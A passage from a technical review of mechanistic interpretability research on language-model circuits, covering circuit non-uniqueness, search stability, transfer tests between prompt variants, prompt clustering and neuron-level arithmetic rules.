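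### The same test on subject-verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main comparisons with prompts in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". In each prompt, the subject came from one frequency band, and a noun of the opposite grammatical number stood between it and the verb. They could match word lengths for only three bands.

Circuits again transferred well between bands. The edges they added to a strict core helped the other bands 94–99% as much as their own. In each model, the looser core recovered on average at least 99.6% of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points.

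Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band, so their structure differed little. Low-frequency circuits weren't consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from high to low frequency. This supports the view that the uneven transfer on the copying task came from circuit size and not from word frequency in general. The researchers didn't repeat the activation swaps on this task.

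### Keeping all of a unit's connections

For these comparisons, the researchers ablated every edge outside the circuit, whereas many studies keep all the outgoing edges of the circuit's units. The researchers scored the strict core using both methods.

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core was right about 12% of the time with only its own edges and about 97% with all the outgoing edges of its units, an inflation of 85 points. The inflation was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points. The strict core lacks many edges that the full circuits have, so these figures don't mean that a typical published score is 85 points too high. But they show how an incomplete set of edges can look like a working circuit. Two circuits with different edges but the same units would also get identical scores under the looser rule.

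### Many valid explanations of one small network

In the frequency study, the alternative circuits came from a search that can stop at different answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed that source of variation by using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. XOR can be "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron's activations may fit more than one reading. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

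They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to learn several gates at once, up to four. A language model learns many tasks, which might leave less room for alternative readings, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it will.

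### Faithful circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the edges, as other searches do, but penalised reusing edges from circuits they had already found. They also set everything outside a circuit to zero.

On the indirect-object task, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both gave the right name the higher probability on every prompt, although they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

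Those 11 edges alone gave the right answer over 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced them to three, which were right 86.7% of the time. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover that attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The three-edge circuit has no input to the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, using a head that lowers that answer's logit in the full model. High accuracy would then be poor evidence that the circuit matches the model's computation.

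Chen and colleagues argue that no edge is essential. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits already found lowered those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. A new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They found accurate circuits without these edges only by searching separately for each order of the names.

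The metric affects how different the circuits look. With another mask-learning method, the lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 0.064 when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's full output. The looser requirement therefore explains some of the variety, but circuits that matched the full output still differed from one another.

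### Repeated runs that disagree and runs that agree

Circuits can also differ because the search estimates each edge's importance from a limited set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

Even with exact patching, an edge's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. To see how this variation affects whole circuits, the researchers resampled the dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and repeated the search each time. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling leaves out about 37% of the original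 prompts and repeats others, which may be why it lowered the overlap more than new data did.

The settings also affected which circuit was found. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the indirect-object task, the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap shows only that poor circuits can differ.

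In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) got much more consistent results with EAP-IG. In their prompts, the next word after "The bridge was inspected by the" should name someone who can inspect a bridge, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like "storm". Their metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus that of more than 400 nouns for things. In each of four models, circuits from three different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

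It may have helped that all the prompts used one template, that the researchers kept only those on which the model had a clear preference, and that they averaged over hundreds of nouns, which reduces the influence of any one word. Using EAP-IG may also have helped, because it scores each edge separately, so two edges that do the same job can both rank highly, whereas ACDC may keep only the one it tests last.

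Punzo and colleagues also removed the circuit from the model and searched again, but found no strong backup. This doesn't rule one out, because EAP-IG, unlike the mask in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, doesn't search for sets of edges that work well together. They caution that their circuits are not unique descriptions of the model's computation.

Overlap can also be high for uninteresting reasons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it. Ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did, largely because the circuits contained the same MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to the task but inconsistent across examples.

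### Two readings of non-uniqueness

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many ways to produce a behaviour, and that researchers should stop presenting it as the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also rejects the claim that a single search identifies the only circuit, but treats the different circuits as interchangeable descriptions of one computation.

The nearly separate indirect-object circuits support the first reading, as do the small networks, where an exhaustive search found conflicting algorithms that fit equally well. The copying task supports the second, because the circuits transfer and the core contains the heads known to copy sequences. Neither set of results establishes that a language model normally runs several independent mechanisms for one task. According to the frequency study, showing this would require ablating several of the circuits.

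Unstable searches are weaker evidence for either reading. Méloux and colleagues point out that too little data can make results vary even if only one circuit is correct. A search could also be perfectly stable when several circuits are correct, if it always made the same choice between equivalent edges.

Stability is still worth measuring, because an edge that appears in only one run is a poor basis for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resampled datasets. The frequency study recommends at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges found in most runs. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge recurs when the analysis settings change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a method for finding circuits in image models that overlap by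 more than 0.95 across 40 runs, even for the least stable of the 100 image categories tested.

To claim that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input, researchers also need a transfer test, which runs each circuit on the other's prompts. If both circuits work, having different edges isn't enough to justify the claim. Passing the test doesn't prove that the computation is the same, since a circuit could compute the right answer differently, as the three-edge circuit probably does.

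Failed transfer is also informative if the full model can still do the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found such failures between variants of a single task. The animacy circuits were stable, but when both the sentences and the target nouns changed, they were right only 5–52% of the time, while the full models were right 84–94% of the time.

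## One task in several wordings: does it have one mechanism?

The frequency study changed only which words appeared in its prompts, and its circuits transferred between frequency bands. Other changes alter a prompt more, but a human reader would still see the same task. For example, a question about a list of boxes can ask about the first box or the eighth. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested whether one circuit covers such variants. They also showed that a standard search returns a single circuit even when the prompts clearly call for two mechanisms.

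### Two tasks in one circuit

The researchers combined prompts from two tasks that have little in common, addition (such as "10 + 50 =") and entity binding, which requires the model to match items to containers. An entity-binding prompt might put the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "medicine". The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B, kept 5% of the edges, and tested each circuit on new prompts from each task.

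| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit is much use on the other task, but the mixed prompts gave one circuit that works on both.

This happens because the search scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Suppose one edge has an effect of 0.8 on addition and none on entity binding, a second has 0.6 on entity binding and none on addition, and a third has 0.1 on both. On an even mixture, their averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. A circuit of two edges would contain the first two, although no prompt uses both. If only a tenth of the prompts were additions, the first edge would average 0.08 and the third would replace it. The circuit can therefore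 omit a mechanism that few prompts use.

A circuit that contains two separate mechanisms can score as well on faithfulness as one that contains a single mechanism. In the invented example, the second edge has no effect on addition prompts, so including it doesn't lower faithfulness on those prompts.

The real mixed circuit looks much like this. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one contains just 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it loses no faithfulness on addition. A circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges evidently has room for a second mechanism.

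Other tasks and models gave similar results with EAP-IG. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every circuit found with an even mix of the two tasks' prompts scored at least 0.46 on both tasks, while 13 of the 20 single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect objects, but the circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.63 on both tasks.

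Mixing doesn't always happen. With EAP, the half-and-half circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

### Testing a circuit on other wordings

A dataset for a single task could hide a mixture of the same kind. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that few earlier studies had tested circuits on prompts outside the format used to find them. Rai, Geva and Yao ran such tests on 32 variants of four tasks (indirect objects, entity binding, addition and repeated sequences) in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The indirect-object variants include prompts with a third person, passive verbs, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. The entity-binding variants differ in the length of the list, the position of the item in question, the punctuation and the labels on the boxes.

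They found a circuit for each variant, paired variants that differ in one respect, and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Their measure compares two circuits on the same target prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of the target variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit

Some shortfall could come from the particular prompts in the test. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and scored the variant's own circuit on each. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores as the variant's noise floor. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They excluded one pair with a floor of about 122 points, where the full model scored barely above the empty circuit and the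 ratio became unstable.

Of the remaining 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task.

In Qwen2.5, on lists of eight items, the circuit found for the eighth item transfers to the first item, but the reverse transfer is weak. On prompts about the eighth item, the eighth-item circuit scores 0.93 and the first-item circuit only 0.27. On prompts about the first item, the eighth-item circuit scores 1.22, higher than the first-item circuit's 0.80.

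One-way transfer doesn't establish two mechanisms. The eighth-item circuit contains enough edges to answer both kinds of question, so the first-item circuit may lack a part that matters only later in the list. Other circuits can also match a variant's own circuit more easily when that circuit performs poorly. In the frequency study, uneven transfer coincided with differences in circuit size, but here every circuit has the same share of edges.

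The test also penalises only scores that are too low. A faithfulness of 1.22 counts as successful transfer, although it is about as far from the full model's score of 1 as 0.80 is.

### Pairs that fail in both directions

The researchers claim distinct mechanisms only for the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers. In each table cell, the first score is for the variant's own circuit and the second is for the transferred circuit.

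| Model | Variant A | Variant B | Scores on A | Scores on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | Letters | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 | Names | Letters | 0.93, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 | Names | Letters | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1 | Three people | Extra text about one person | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 | Third item | Eighth item | 1.08, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.39 |
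| Qwen2.5 | Fourth item | Eighth item | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 | First item | Eighth item | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 |

Transfer between prompts with names and prompts with letters fails most consistently, in both directions and in all three models. The full models answer at least 98.8% of both kinds of prompt correctly, so the failures aren't due to the models being unable to do the task.

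The letter prompts change more than the names, though. In one, Person X and Person Y go to the store, and the prompt ends with "Person X gave a drink to Person". Because "Person" also appears before each letter earlier in the prompt, induction heads have a match for the final "Person" that the name prompts lack. The model may be using this extra cue rather than treating letters differently from names.

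Some of the failures are also small. On prompts about the fourth item, the eighth-item circuit scores 0.92, which would usually count as good. Its shortfall of 5.9 points only just exceeds the floor of 5.3.

That floor comes from scoring a fixed circuit on resampled test prompts, so it leaves out the variation from repeating the search. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an average overlap of only 0.58, so a second circuit for the same variant might also score a few points lower than the first. The drop from 0.93 to 0.39 is much harder to explain this way.

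### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, and record the highest-scoring edges that together make up 99% of the prompt's total.
2. Compress each record to 20 numbers and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
3. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

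They first tried this on datasets that mixed tasks, and chose the number of groups with a statistic that compares the clustering with clusterings of random data. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. GPT-2 small, for instance, had four groups of indirect-object prompts and three of repeated sequences. Circuits from the sequence groups scored close to zero on nearly all the indirect-object prompts, and vice versa.

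As a control, the researchers split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. Each random group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both. The separation therefore depends on which prompts are grouped together and doesn't come from smaller groups alone.

The evidence is weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, all the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits showed a clear boundary between the two variants, and in a fifth the boundary was weaker. Random groups produced a boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

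The researchers also had to supply the number of groups for these tests. The automatic rule produced a median of ten groups for datasets with only two or three variants.

Clustering can also produce a clean split that reflects only wording. In Llama-3.1, it perfectly separated "10 + 50 =" from "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". But when the researchers tested each variant with the other's circuit, it scored at most 3 points lower than with its own.

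The researchers describe each group as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism. The method assumes that the edge scores reflect how the model computes its answer, and the results depend on the clustering settings. A person still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and the researchers leave open how to assign new prompts to groups.

### Families of indirect-object prompts

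*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, without patching or corrupted prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from the units that affect the logits directly and works out why each attention head attends where it does. It splits the match between query and key into pairs of directions and estimates how much each earlier unit contributes along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become the circuit's edges, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

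The researchers traced indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families that followed the wording.

Both GPT-2 families use name mover head 9.9, but it receives different inputs in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled as marking the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which leads 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

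The signals that reach head 9.9 at the final token point in partly opposite directions in the two families. A single mechanism could produce this. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and one procedure could represent "first" and "second" as opposite values of one variable. However, the families also differ in which units contribute and along which directions, and a change of sign wouldn't explain those differences.

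The labels are less certain than the grouping. An automatic test checked whether each label fitted the texts where its signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. This was true for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

Rai, Geva and Yao tested whether the circuit for one name order in GPT-2 small also works on the other order, and found that it transfers in only one direction. On prompts that name the subject first, the circuit for that order scores 0.85 and the circuit for the other order 0.52. On prompts that name the indirect object first, the scores are 0.55 and 0.59, close enough to count as successful transfer. By this test, the two orders do not clearly have separate mechanisms.

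Franco and colleagues also compared translations of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same heads for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but the signals between the heads often differed.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

Some tasks may involve many mechanisms that don't divide the prompts into neat groups. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found evidence of this in Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from another, randomly chosen calculation and measured how the probabilities of the two calculations' answers changed. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final token, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the result.

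This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when everything else was mean-ablated. The metric was lenient because it divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model answers wrongly.

Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons per MLP layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even.

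Rules like these can single out an answer when they overlap. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes 140 to 160, and a third promotes numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to "226 − 68 =", fits all three.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. To test the rules, they zero-ablated all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell more on prompts to which the rule applied (by an average of 29 points, from 95%) than on other prompts. For each prompt, they then removed neurons whose rules should apply to it. This hurt performance much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

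The researchers defined the types of rule after inspecting the neurons, so another set of categories might fit just as well. They also studied only models that can store a whole number as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time might calculate differently.

In these results, the number of mechanisms depends on the choice of units. A single circuit of heads and MLP layers accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic. When the units are neurons, each calculation uses its own combination of rules, and neighbouring calculations share many of these rules, so there would be no obvious place to divide the calculations into clusters.

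### Different edges and failed transfer

Edge overlap doesn't distinguish the wordings that share a circuit from those that don't. The seven pairs that fail in both directions have overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48. The circuits for symbolic and verbal addition overlap by 0.35, which is within this range, yet each works on the other's prompts. The frequency study also found circuits with different edges that did the same job.

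Two-way failure is stronger evidence, because it shows that neither set of edges is enough for the other variant. But whether a set is enough depends on what replaces the rest of the model. In the entity-binding tests, the corrupted prompt changes only the box named in the question, so the list before the question stays the same. A circuit can then pass without the edges that process the list, but it would need those edges if zeros replaced the missing activations.

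The result can also depend on the search method. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, Llama's letter circuit scored 0.61 on name prompts, close to the name circuit's 0.62, so that pair failed in only one direction. In GPT-2 small, patching each edge directly confirmed the two-way failure, with shortfalls of 28 and 29 points. All these tests used corrupted prompts, and repeating them with averages or zeros would show whether the failures depend on that choice.
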